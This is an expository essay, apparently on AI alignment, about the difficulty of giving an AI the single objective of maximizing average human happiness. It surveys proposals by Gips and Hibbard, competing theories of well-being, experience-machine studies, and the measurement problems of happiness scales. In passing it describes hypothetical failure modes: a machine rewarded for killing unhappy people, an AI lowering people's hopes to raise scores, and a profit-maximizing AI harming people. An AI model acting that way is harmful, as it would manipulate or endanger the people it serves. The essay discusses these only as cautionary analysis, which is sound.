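# Why aggregating human happiness into a single AI objective is harder than it looks

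## The proposal: an AI that maximizes average happiness

One proposal for making a powerful artificial intelligence beneficial is to give it a single goal: make people as happy as possible on average. The designers assign each person a happiness score, add the scores up and divide by the number of people. The AI then takes whichever action leads to the highest result. For n people with scores h1 to hn, the quantity to maximize is

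W = (h1 + h2 + ... + hn) / n

The average objective is to make W as large as possible. The total objective is the same but without dividing by the number of people, so the two can rank outcomes differently only when the number of people can change.

The idea comes from utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of good over bad, counting everyone it affects equally. Jeremy Bentham, who gave the theory its classic form in the late 18th century, took the good to be pleasure and the bad to be pain, so judging an act meant adding up the pleasure and subtracting the pain. Later utilitarians replaced pleasure with other goods, such as satisfied preferences or welfare (how well a person's life goes for that person, however that is best understood), but they kept the arithmetic. Because the theory judges acts by a sum, it looks like something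 a computer could follow, and computer scientists have been exploring that idea for more than thirty years.

### Objectives, utilities and kinds of number

An objective function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and an optimizer is a system that looks for the actions whose outcomes score highest. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), the objective function rates states of the world by the long-term power of all the humans in them, and the optimizer is a robot whose policy tends to steer the world toward higher-rated states. Replacing power with happiness in that design gives something close to the proposal above.

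An AI rarely knows what an action will lead to, so it usually calculates the action's expected value by multiplying each possible outcome's value by its probability and adding up the products. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) gives the example of a robot police officer that sees a hitman aim a gun at a victim. Each man may end up dead, wounded or unhurt, and Hibbard gives each of the nine combinations a value between 0 and 1. With his probabilities, shooting at the hitman has an expected value of 0.764 and holding fire has one of 0.36, so the robot shoots.

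His table of values implicitly gives the victim more weight than the hitman. What happens to the victim can add up to 0.8 to the value of an outcome, while what happens to the hitman can add only up to 0.2. If the two men count equally and the probabilities stay the same, shooting scores about 0.55 and holding fire scores 0.60, so the robot now holds fire. Its method of choosing is the same in both cases, and the change comes entirely from the objective function.

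The word "utility" has two meanings, which causes trouble here. Bentham used it to mean happiness. In decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, it is a number that represents preferences. If someone can compare any two outcomes, and never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then each outcome can be given a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes they prefer. These numbers don't measure pleasure. A novelist might rather finish a book that makes her miserable than take a pleasant holiday. Finishing the book then has more utility in the decision theorist's sense, even though the holiday has more in Bentham's.

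A ranking alone supports only an ordinal measure, which gives the order of states. If Ana likes tea better than coffee and coffee better than water, the numbers 3, 2, 1 record this as well as 100, 2, 1. A cardinal measure also gives the relative size of the differences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to derive one from preferences among gambles. If Ana is indifferent between coffee for certain and a fifty-fifty chance of tea or water, coffee is halfway between the other two on her scale. If her preferences among gambles also meet two conditions, continuity and independence, there is a utility scale on which she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Only the zero and the unit of that scale are arbitrary.

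Maximizing average happiness requires cardinal scores because it weighs one person's gain against another's loss. Ana's choices between gambles determine her own scale but not how it compares with Ben's.

### Proposals made in earnest

James Gips, a computer scientist at Boston College, wrote down a general version of the formula at the start of the 1990s. Gips (1991), in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, listed what a robot would need in order to reason from consequences: a description of the world, a way to generate possible actions, a way to predict what each would bring about, and a way to rate the resulting situation. The ethics is in the rating, which he wrote as

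Σ wi pi

where pi is the pleasure, happiness or goodness that falls to person i and wi is that person's weight. Set one weight to 1 and all the others to 0, and the formula describes an egoist. Equal weights give Bentham's theory, and weights of 1/n give W. Gips was surveying the options more than recommending this one. He doubted that anyone could predict happiness "in a way that is additive, or even comparable", and he asked whether fetuses, whales or robots would count as persons.

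Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin went further and proposed making happiness the goal of a superhuman machine. He thought laws like those Isaac Asimov invented for fictional robots would fail, because laws are ambiguous and a very intelligent machine could look for loopholes. Machines learn from reinforcement, so designers should choose what reinforces them. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed that engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then wire what those machines learned into more intelligent machines as a basic emotion, so that human happiness reinforces the machines' behavior positively and human unhappiness reinforces it negatively. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness, health and wealth, and take those predictions as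 rewards.

In the 2001 column, Hibbard warned against "a single number such as maximizing average human happiness", since such a number might reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people. His model was a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where they need it. He repeated both the proposal and the warning in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*. An essay on Read the Sequences, a website of writings on reasoning and AI, quotes the column to show that people do hold the views the essay criticizes. A dispute followed over whether Hibbard's machine would end up mass-producing smiling faces.

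By 2006 averaging had returned, with safeguards. In a mailing-list exchange, *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) set out conditions for a machine that learns from human happiness. The machine should combine many people's happiness in a way, "such as by averaging", that gives it no reason simply to raise or lower the number of people. It should treat the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it gains nothing by killing an unhappy person, and weigh unhappiness more heavily than happiness. It should also model what makes each person happy in the long term and how people affect one another.

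*Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, which Hibbard first posted in 2014, turns this into mathematics. Its seventh chapter rates a possible future by

Σ ud / |D|

where D is the set of all humans, |D| is their number and ud is the value that person d places on that future. The machine obtains ud from a simulation. One system, which only observes, learns a model of the world, including its people, from conversations that a large number of separate assistant programs hold with one person each. A second system acts. For every future it considers, it lets its model of each person, as that person is today, explore a visualization of that future and answer with a value between 0 and 1. These limits are also Hibbard's way of putting everyone on one scale. The system adds up the answers and divides by the number of people. Hibbard finally settled on a variant that gives more credit for raising low values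 than for raising high ones, though it too sums over all humans and divides by how many there are.

Between 2001 and 2014, Hibbard also changed what the machine responds to, from outward signs of happiness to the values people would assign to a future if they could look at it. He allows that those values may be selfish or altruistic. A parent might give a high value to a future in which she is worse off and her children thrive. In the terms above, he moved partway from utility as happiness toward utility as preference, but he still used an average.

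*The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005) sketched a more practical design, a household robot that would maximize human well-being. It separates the standard of right action, which comes from utilitarianism, from the procedure for choosing under uncertainty, which comes from decision theory. The robot would read its user's heart signal and blood pressure, call an ambulance if it detected a stroke, and mop the kitchen floor when nobody was likely to walk across it. Well-being here means staying alive and uninjured. The first model would watch over only one person, so it would not have to combine the well-being of different people.

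### Why it appeals

Much of the proposal's appeal is its impartiality. W gives every person the same weight, so nobody counts for more because they are rich or own the machine. Hibbard argues that without a way to combine many people's values, a powerful AI can serve the values of only one person, who becomes a dictator.

The objective is also about people, unlike many things companies might tell an AI to maximize. Hibbard imagines a corporation whose chief executive, unable to follow the AI's model of society, tells it to maximize profits. The AI will then harm people whenever doing so is profitable and it can escape the legal consequences. An AI that maximizes average happiness seems at first to avoid this problem, because its target is people's own happiness.

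An AI that maximizes a single number can also decide what to do when rules conflict. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm, which leaves a police robot stuck when it can protect one person only by injuring another. Some critics reply that one person's pain and another's pleasure are not comparable. Hibbard answers that societies compare them whenever they decide how much to spend on health care or schooling, and that if people do not tell powerful AI systems how to make such choices, the systems will make them some other way. This is a good argument for ranking outcomes somehow, but a much weaker one for ranking them by average happiness, because, as Hibbard points out, numbers can express any complete and consistent set of preferences, including those of someone who cares mainly about rules.

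Another attraction of the proposal is that happiness might be measurable. The online textbook AI Safety Book, in its section *Happiness*, describes a "wellbeing function" that would score each action open to an AI by its effect on human wellbeing. Researchers have built partial versions by training models on people's ratings of video clips and short written scenarios. One such model gives −4.6 to pulling a lever so that a train hits one person instead of three, and −7.9 to leaving the lever alone. It gives −6 to touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a plugged-in charger, which Amazon's voice assistant Alexa once suggested to a ten-year-old girl. The textbook adds that people often choose badly for their own happiness, and that an AI could be impartial and analyze far more data than they can. It also acknowledges that the task is large, since a seventy-year life contains about half a billion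 waking moments if each lasts about three seconds.

The hope of measuring happiness well enough to hold someone accountable for it has also reached policy. In November 2026 the legal scholar Sandra Wachter was due to present *Optimising for happiness in EU technology policy*, a seminar at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. The proposal would require AI companies seeking public subsidies to predict measurable benefits for public happiness and then answer for the results. It covers what governments ask of companies and does not set goals for the AI systems themselves.

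Among AI researchers, the aim of improving human happiness has more support than the formula of maximizing its average. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, whose authors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI that actively supports human flourishing, but they warn against treating well-being as a single objective to maximize, because people should author their own lives. The formula is common in technical work. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) defines "utilitarian social welfare" as the sum of each user type's expected utility, weighted by how common that type is, which is a population average. Utilitarian goals for AI are also disputed. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. That goal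 differs greatly from maximizing average human happiness, largely because it rests on a different view of whose happiness counts.

### Three people and two plans

Suppose an AI must choose between two plans that affect three people, Ana, Ben and Chidi. Their happiness scores would be as follows.

| | Ana | Ben | Chidi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 8 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Plan Y | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.67 |

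An AI that maximizes average happiness picks Plan X. Compared with Plan Y, Ana and Ben each gain 2 points and Chidi loses 3, so the total rises from 17 to 18. Someone had to make five choices before the AI could reach this result.

1. What h is. Ana's 8 could stand for how pleasant her days feel, how satisfied she is with her life, or how far she has what she wants, and these can come apart.
2. How to measure it. A questionnaire, a camera that reads faces and a model's prediction may each give a different figure for the same person, and the figures must be cardinal for an average to make sense.
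3. Whether the units match between people. The sum treats one point of Chidi's as exactly as large as one point of Ana's.
4. Why one should average. Plan X leaves Chidi at 2, and a rule that paid special attention to the worst-off person could use the same six scores and choose differently.
5. Who the n people are. The table has three columns because someone decided that three people count, and a real AI's actions would also affect children, foreigners and people not yet born.

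Plan X wins by a third of a point. A different answer to any one of the five questions can make Plan Y win, even if nothing changes in the lives Ana, Ben and Chidi would lead under either plan.

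## What should be counted as happiness

Ben's score under Plan X was 8, but nobody has decided what the 8 measures. Philosophers and psychologists offer four main candidates. Two of them, pleasure and life satisfaction, are states of mind. Most researchers use "happiness" to mean a state of mind, according to the website Happiness and Well-Being. The other two, fulfilled desires and a list of objective goods, are accounts of welfare in general, which may depend on facts the person never learns. A designer could use any of the four as h.

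### Four candidates for h

Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain make a person's life go better or worse for them. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, traces the view to Bentham and David Hume and says that nearly all modern philosophers find it implausible. It still has defenders, including Roger Crisp, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer. Fred Feldman defends a version in which pleasure is an attitude of enjoyment rather than a sensation, so a runner may take great pleasure in a run even while her legs ache.

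Life-satisfaction theorists ask people to judge their lives as a whole. L. W. Sumner gave this approach its best-known philosophical defence, and large surveys use something like it when they ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. The approach is attractive, as the psychology blog Replication Index explains, because people judge by their own standards rather than a researcher's, so one person may consider her moral values and another how much pleasure he has had.

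On the desire account, which economists favour, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. In *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues recount, following Sumner, that economists first used choices as a stand-in for happiness because they thought nobody could observe happiness. Over the 20th century they forgot that choices were a stand-in and came to treat satisfied preferences as welfare itself. The simple version of the account has a problem with desires based on false beliefs. If a thirsty man wants the glass in front of him because he believes it holds lemonade, but it holds liquid soap, he is no better off for drinking it. Richard Brandt, Peter Railton and others therefore count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. An AI could not observe those desires in anyone's behaviour and would have to predict them.

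Objective-list theorists think that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Knowledge, friendship and achievement are the usual examples. The AI Safety Book suggests adding autonomy, which would count against an AI that imposed good experiences on people. It also notes that if nothing on the list benefits people unless they freely choose it and are happy with it, it becomes unclear whether the list still contains several different goods.

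### One deceived man, four scores

Suppose that under Plan X Ben enjoys his days, but his family and friends despise him and pretend to care about him because they want his money. He never finds out. Shelly Kagan argued against hedonism with a similar case, in which a businessman is happily unaware that everyone around him is lying. Ben's scores might be as follows.

He still scores 8 on the hedonist account, since the deception does not change how his days feel. He scores 7 on life satisfaction because he once hoped for a better career. On the desire account, he scores 4 if half the weight goes to being loved, which scores 0, and half to a comfortable home and a decent job, which score 8. On the objective list account, he scores 3 if four goods have equal weight: enjoyment at 8, achievement at 4, and friendship and knowledge of his own life both at 0.

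Suppose the pretence ends under Plan Y. Ben is less cheerful but has a few honest friends, and he scores 6 on every account of happiness. Ana's and Chidi's scores don't change.

| What h measures | Ben under Plan X | Average under Plan X | Average under Plan Y | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure minus pain | 8 | 6 | 5.67 | Plan X |
| Life satisfaction | 7 | 5.67 | 5.67 | A tie |
| Fulfilled desires | 4 | 4.67 | 5.67 | Plan Y |
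| Objective goods | 3 | 4.33 | 5.67 | Plan Y |

The result also depends on the weights within an account. If being loved carried less than an eighth of the total weight among Ben's desires, Plan X would win on the desire account as well.

Most laypeople lean toward the hedonist's verdict on a cheerful, satisfied man whose family and friends despise him. In *Happiness and well-being*, Kneer and Haybron (2024) had participants rate such a man's life before and after learning that he was despised. His state of mind influenced the ratings most both times, whether the question was how happy he was or how good his life was. Learning that he was despised lowered ratings of "good life" and "doing well" more than ratings of "happy".

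Bronsteen and colleagues compared the theories more directly. Each of their 1,128 participants read about one person and rated, from 1 to 7, how well that person's life was going. In one story, Jenny is happy teaching ballet in a small town, but she always wanted to be a famous ballerina in Paris. In another, she has achieved that dream and is miserable. In stories of this type, happy people who lacked what they wanted received an average rating of 5.57, and unhappy people who had it received 3.71. In stories that contrasted happiness with objective success, happy people without success averaged 5.02, and unhappy people with it averaged 3.89.

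These results are weaker evidence for hedonism than they look. The unhappy Jenny feels bad from morning to night, and it is hard to know whether her fame is as good as her misery is bad. The researchers concede that they could not match the two for strength. In an earlier experiment they ran with 1,253 people, getting what one wants and achieving something each raised the ratings too, though happiness raised them more. Professional philosophers also disagree with the public. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed them, 53% accepted the objective list, 19% desire satisfaction and 13% hedonism, so even settling the definition by vote would require deciding who should vote.

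### The experience machine

Robert Nozick published the most famous argument against hedonism in 1974. He asked readers to imagine a machine that can give them any experience they like. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, and it would seem to them that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. If all that matters is how life feels, they should plug in. Nozick expected people to refuse, and concluded that something else matters to them, such as contact with reality.

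Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, asked 79 first-year students to choose between the machine and reality, and 66 preferred reality. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains, most people wanting something does not by itself make it good for them. The argument also needs the value of reality to be the best explanation of why they refuse the machine, and critics have found other explanations. About a third of the students who refused gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out, such as that the machine might break down.

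Felipe De Brigard tested another explanation in 2010 by reversing the story. In the version that The Chronicle of Higher Education describes, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to leave. De Brigard gave small groups of students different accounts of their life outside. Only 3 of the 24 students who were told it was life in a maximum-security prison chose reality, compared with about half of those who were told it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. Among students told only that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, 59% chose to stay in the machine.

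Nozick argued that most people would refuse to plug into a machine that gave them pleasant experiences, because they care about reality as well as pleasure. De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave it for their real life. When that life was in prison, most chose to stay. We learn little from this, because a hedonist would also stay. When it was the life of a rich artist in Monaco, half still chose to stay, although leaving would have given them both reality and great pleasure. De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. If he is right, many of Nozick's readers may also refuse the machine because they want to keep the life they have, and not because they value reality as such.

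Weijers then tried to remove the status quo bias. His participants advised a stranger who has learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and that nearly all his best experiences came in the machine. Of these participants, 55% recommended the machine, compared with 16% who would enter Nozick's. Weijers (2019) breaks down the difference of about 40 percentage points in later conference slides, *There's No Place Like Home*. Cutting irrelevant details from the story accounted for 16 points, and choosing for a stranger instead of oneself accounted for 12. Splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality, the change aimed most directly at status quo bias, accounted for another 12, less than a third of the shift.

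Even that third may not be a bias. Basil Smith objected that people who leave a familiar life lose particular friends and a home, and that wanting to keep them is rational. In a test described in the slides, 42% of 140 American adults said they should accept a permanent place in a machine. Among 101 others, who read that their family and friends had all already gone into machines of their own, 68% said they should. Much of the apparent attachment to reality therefore seems to be about staying with other people.

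Boris's choice is also a flawed test of hedonism. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that life in the machine is far more pleasant than life outside, so someone could care about reality and still think that so much pleasure outweighs it. When Rowland ran the survey again with both lives equally happy, 73 of 81 participants chose reality for Boris.

Hedonists can reply, first, that Rowland gave no option for saying that the two lives are equally good, which is the hedonist's answer. This is a fair complaint about the design, but only one of the 73 participants said, when explaining their choice, that it made no difference. The second and better reply is that when pleasure is equal, choosing reality sacrifices none, so even someone who is nearly certain that hedonism is true should choose reality in case hedonism is false. De Lazari-Radek and Singer add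 that people may be admiring the real life for what it contributes to others, which is a moral judgment and not one about Boris's own good.

So the surveys do not refute hedonism, but they do show how much a designer must accept to adopt it. If h is pleasure minus pain, an AI that can give Boris 8.01 in the machine and 8.00 outside it must prefer the machine. People who would enter the machine for a much better life might still refuse to enter it for a hundredth of a point. The same applies to wireheading, which needs no simulated world.

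### Contentment in bad conditions

The machine gives people good experiences and a false picture of the world. In the reverse case, people see their situation clearly enough but have stopped minding it. Jon Elster called the result adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The fox does not notice that failing changed his mind, which for Elster distinguishes him from someone who deliberately trains herself to want less.

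Amartya Sen saw the same process at work in severe poverty. He drew on a health survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, though Sen had good reason to think the widows were no healthier. Martha Nussbaum later described women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but showed no anger about their situation until they learned from a government programme that they could expect better.

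An AI told to maximize average happiness could find it easier to lower people's hopes than to improve their lives. If Chidi, who scores 2 under Plan X, slowly gives up hope of anything better and comes to report 5, the average rises from 6 to 7 though his conditions haven't changed. Simple desire accounts don't prevent this, because a desire someone has lost no longer counts as unfulfilled.

A hedonist can answer that Sen's survey was about health. It shows that the widows' reports were a poor guide to their physical condition, but not how they felt from day to day. Hunger hurts regardless of what a person expects, and an accurate measure of pain would detect it. When adaptation does remove suffering, as when someone who has lost the use of her legs builds a life she enjoys, it seems perverse to say she is as badly off as she was in the first week. I think this is the hedonist's strongest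 argument, but it does not apply to people who have come to feel fine about being treated badly.

Sumner defends life satisfaction by counting a person's verdict only if it is informed and autonomous. This excludes Ben's 7, because he is deceived, and the contentment of someone who was brought up to expect nothing. But somebody must then decide whose satisfaction qualifies, and the theory's main attraction was that it left the standards to each person. Sen and Nussbaum instead judge lives largely by what people are actually able to do and be, such as whether they can eat properly, read and move about freely. This sometimes means telling contented people that they are badly off.

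### Adding up one person's moments

Even if a designer decides to measure happiness by pleasure and pain, they must combine the many moments of each person's life before they can average across people. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes how an episode feels while it lasts from how the person rates it afterwards. These two measures can differ even on which of two episodes was worse.

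In *When More Pain is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman and colleagues (1993) had people hold one hand in painfully cold 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In a longer trial, people held the other hand in the same water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more as the water warmed to 15 °C, which still hurt but less. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, nearly 70% picked the longer one, according to Mind Hacks' *Why you might prefer more pain* (2013).

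Made-up ratings show how this can happen. Suppose the pain is 8 in each of the first 60 seconds of both trials, and 6 in each of the long trial's 30 extra seconds. Total pain is then 480 for the short trial and 660 for the long one. But if people remember roughly the average of the worst moment and the last, they remember the short trial as an 8 and the long one as a 7.

Patients' memories follow a similar pattern. In 1996 Redelmeier and Kahneman compared what patients remembered of painful procedures with the ratings they had given minute by minute. Remembered pain correlated with pain at the worst moment and during the last three minutes, and patients did not remember long procedures as especially bad. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a randomized trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum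 for up to three minutes before taking it out, which is uncomfortable but not very painful. These patients rated their final minutes 1.7 out of 10 for pain, against 2.5 in the other group, and afterwards rated the whole experience 4.4 for discomfort, against 4.9.

The trial does not clearly show that patients prefer more pain to less, though people often cite it as proof. The extended procedures lasted about a minute longer on average (27.6 minutes against 26.8), and average pain was slightly lower (3.5 against 3.7). Multiplying duration by average pain gives about 97 pain-minutes for the extended group and 99 for the other, so total pain was about the same. The cold-water experiment is clearer evidence because the same people went through both conditions.

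An AI that minimizes remembered pain would add the extra minutes to the colonoscopy. An AI that minimizes felt pain would leave them out if it considered only the procedure, but it might add them if it also considered the patient's later years, as a hedonist would. A better memory may make a patient less afraid and more willing to come back for screening, which would affect the pleasure and pain of those years. The evidence for this is thin. In the trial, 53% of the extended group returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, although it became statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for the patients' medical history.

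Adding up moments also assumes that each moment counts equally whenever it comes, and that its contribution doesn't depend on what happened before or after. *Back to Kahneman*, a later critique, argues that it may be hard to find slices of life independent enough to add this way. If two lives contained the same moments in opposite orders, one climbing out of misery and the other sinking into it, many people would not call them equally good.

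The case for counting life satisfaction as happiness is strongest when people's daily moods differ from how they judge their lives. The parents of a newborn may have worse days than before and still be glad of the life they have, and it isn't obvious that they are making a mistake. Kahneman came round to a similar view, saying in a 2018 interview that people seem to care more about being satisfied with their lives than about being happy from moment to moment.

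### Income and the different measures

Research on income shows how the choice of h can change the findings. In 2010 Kahneman and Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey of Americans. When people rated their lives on a ladder from worst possible to best possible, their ratings kept rising with income. Their feelings on the previous day, such as enjoyment, sadness and worry, did not improve with income beyond about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed Americans, at random moments, how they felt right then, and found no such plateau.

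Killingsworth and Kahneman resolved the conflict in 2023, with Barbara Mellers mediating. In the app data, the feelings of the unhappiest fifth or so improved with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. For most other people, happiness kept rising with the logarithm of income, meaning that each doubling was associated with about the same gain. For the happiest 30%, it rose faster above $100,000. Kahneman and Deaton had in effect measured unhappiness, because the 2010 survey asked yes-or-no questions about feelings, and so many people said yes to the pleasant ones that the answers could not distinguish the fairly happy from the very happy.

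None of these differences is large. A fourfold difference in income was associated with about the same difference in feeling as a weekend, and less than a third of the difference associated with a headache. In 2024 Killingsworth added that people worth millions of dollars were clearly more satisfied with life than people earning over $500,000 a year.

These findings compare richer people with poorer ones, but an AI would need evidence about what happens when a person's income changes. In 2024, Sarah Miller, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues reported on a trial that gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. This group had less stress and better mental health in the first year than 2,000 people who received $50 a month, but the advantage had faded by the second year.

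### What people have in mind when they answer

Researchers usually assume they know which kind of happiness a survey question measures. In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021) asked the respondents. They randomly assigned each of 3,040 Americans one of eight questions, then had them use sliders to report what they had considered in answering. The choice of question alone changed the median answer, which was 8 out of 10 for happiness and life satisfaction but 6 for the ladder. People who answered the ladder or life-satisfaction question said they gave more weight to income than to their mental health and emotional life, while those who answered the happiness question said they weighted the two about equally. This may be part of why ladder answers are so closely correlated with income.

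The answers matched none of the standard theories. On the three common questions, people gave most weight to the present moment and to that day, but also a good deal to the past and the future. The period an answer covers changes how large an estimated effect is. If an answer describes current welfare, the estimated cost of losing a job is a single sum, but if it describes a whole lifetime, the same estimate implies that sum every year. Men and people with jobs said they thought more about their whole lives than women and the unemployed did, so two people who give the same number may be rating different stretches of time.

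People who rated their family's well-being reported putting much more weight on their family than people who rated their "personal well-being", and the personal question came closest to measuring how one's own life is going now. These differences fit the wording of the questions, which gives some reason to trust the reports, though one may doubt that people can report so precisely on an answer that took them about 13 seconds.

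Most respondents had also considered other people at least a little, including 75% of those who answered the happiness question and a higher share for the other questions. This is a problem for anyone who wants to add up the answers. Suppose Ana's answer reflects her own welfare and her son's equally, while her son's answer reflects only his own. The sum then counts her son's welfare one and a half times and Ana's only half.

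## Turning a feeling into a number

Suppose the designer settles on life satisfaction and asks people to rate it from 0 to 10. Even if they rated only their own lives and all used the scale in the same way, which they do not, there would still be a gap between what Chidi feels and the 2 he ticks.

Economists use the term "reporting function" for the rule that turns a person's feeling into an answer. One can picture it as ten thresholds along a line of increasing satisfaction, with Chidi answering 2 if he falls between the second and third. His answer places him below everyone who answers 3, but it doesn't show how far below, because nobody can see where the thresholds lie. The answers by themselves are therefore ordinal, but W requires cardinal scores.

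### Equal steps

Anyone who averages satisfaction ratings assumes that every step on the scale covers the same amount of satisfaction. Researchers in psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, have long disputed whether such ratings justify that assumption (Fabian, 2024).

The assumption matters for the choice between Plan X and Plan Y. Plan X has the higher average because Ana and Ben together gain four steps, each going from 6 to 8, while Chidi loses three, going from 5 to 2. If each step between 2 and 5 is more than a third larger than each step between 6 and 8, Plan Y produces more satisfaction, and an AI that averages the raw answers picks the wrong plan.

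On a happiness scale with three answers, everyone in group A might answer 2, while in group B 40% answer 1 and 60% answer 3. Which group has the higher average depends on the values a researcher gives the three answers.

| Values of the three answers | Group A | Group B | Happier group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2.2 | B |
| 1, 2.2, 3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | A tie |
| 1, 2.8, 3 | 2.8 | 2.2 | A |

All three sets of values use the same answers and rank them in the same order. Group A leads whenever the step from 1 to 2 is more than one and a half times the step from 2 to 3. A designer who says the lower step is larger is making a claim about how people feel. This is separate from a moral decision to give the unhappy more weight, and a designer could accept either one without the other. The two are easy to confuse because both can push the result the same way.

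### Bond and Lang's result

The example is artificial, but Bond and Lang (2019) argued in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* that the same problem affects nearly all real comparisons. They concluded that researchers can almost never tell from survey answers in a few ordered categories which of two groups is happier on average.

Part of the difficulty is the labelling, as in the table. But even if the labels were exactly right, people who tick the same box may not feel the same. Suppose answers 1, 2 and 3 cover the ranges 0.5 to 1.5, 1.5 to 2.5 and 2.5 to 3.5 on the true scale, so the steps are equal. If everyone in group A is at 2.4, they all answer 2, so the group's average score is 2 although its true average is 2.4. If 40% of group B are at 1 and 60% are at 3, the group's average score and true average are both 2.2. Group B therefore scores higher, although group A is happier.

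In their empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) give the conditions for ranking two groups' happiness without assuming anything about labels or about variation within a category. On a three-answer scale, A is certainly happier than B only if nobody in A gives the lowest answer, nobody in B gives the highest, and the share of A giving the highest answer is at least as large as the share of B giving the middle one. The lowest and highest categories have no outer limit, so a few members of A in the bottom category could be miserable enough to lower the whole group's average. Bond and Lang checked nine well-known research topics, including marriage, disability and inflation, and found no pair of groups that met these conditions.

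Researchers usually add an assumption: on some scale, happiness within each group follows a bell curve. The answers then yield a mean μ and a variance σ² (a measure of spread) for each group. Bond and Lang show that this fixes the ranking on every other scale only if the two variances are exactly equal. Suppose group A has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.5, while group B has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1. A leads. Now replace each person's happiness h with e^(ch), where c is a positive number. Everyone stays in the same order, but the upper end of the scale stretches, and a group's average becomes

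e^(cμ + c²σ²/2)

A larger spread now raises the average, which helps B. The two groups tie at

c = 2(μA − μB) / (σB² − σA²) = 2(0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4

and B leads at any higher value of c. If the more spread-out group had started ahead, stretching the lower end of the scale would have reversed the ranking instead. Since two variances estimated from large samples practically never come out identical, some stretch will nearly always do it.

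One of their cases is the Easterlin paradox, the economist Richard Easterlin's finding that rising national income does not seem to make a country happier over time. In American survey data from 1973 to 2006, average happiness on the bell-curve scale fell slightly as income per head rose, and the spread of happiness also fell. Stretching the lower end of the scale far enough makes average happiness rise with income, which removes the paradox.

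### When no relabelling can change the order

Bond and Lang show that changing the scale can reverse a finding, but how much this matters depends on how strange the new scale has to be. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) examined this question in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* and found a simple test for the labelling part of the problem.

Consider groups A and B again. Call the step from answer 1 to answer 2 g1, and the step from answer 2 to answer 3 g2. All of A got past the first step but only 60% of B did, so B is 40 percentage points behind there. None of A got past the second step and 60% of B did, so B is 60 points ahead. B's lead in the averages is therefore

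0.6 × g2 − 0.4 × g1

With equal steps of 1, the lead is 0.2. One term is positive and the other is negative, so a large enough g1 makes the expression negative.

Kaiser and Vendrik prove that relabelling cannot reverse a comparison if, and only if, the same group has the larger share of people past every step. Suppose that in group C 10% answer 1, 50% answer 2 and 40% answer 3, while in group D the shares are 30%, 40% and 30%. More of C than of D got past the first step (90% against 70%) and the second (40% against 30%), so C has the higher average on any scale that keeps the answers in order. The same test works for a factor such as income, after controlling for other differences between people. Its effect on the share of people past each step must have the same sign at every step.

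The test assumes that the average happiness of the people who give a particular answer doesn't vary with the factor under study. Bond and Lang don't accept this assumption. Kaiser and Vendrik reply that when a finding passes the test, a reversal has to come from the far ends of the bell curve, which has no limits, and that nobody has observed people there behaving as the reversal requires. They call such reversals highly speculative. A lack of evidence for differences within a category doesn't show that there are none, but Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, checked by collecting both whole-number and continuous ratings of life satisfaction, which gave nearly identical results. On scales with many answers, variation within a category seems to be a minor worry.

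Kaiser and Vendrik also point out that some alternative scales are extreme. If a researcher replaces each answer h on a 0 to 10 scale with e^h, the step from 9 to 10 becomes more than 8,000 times as large as the step from 0 to 1. They applied their test to 557,999 observations from a German survey with eleven possible answers. No relabelling could reverse the finding that unemployed people are less satisfied, and none could reverse the link between income and satisfaction once they controlled for things like age, education and hours worked. Without controls, a relabelling could reverse the income result only by making each step about 24 times as large as the one below it.

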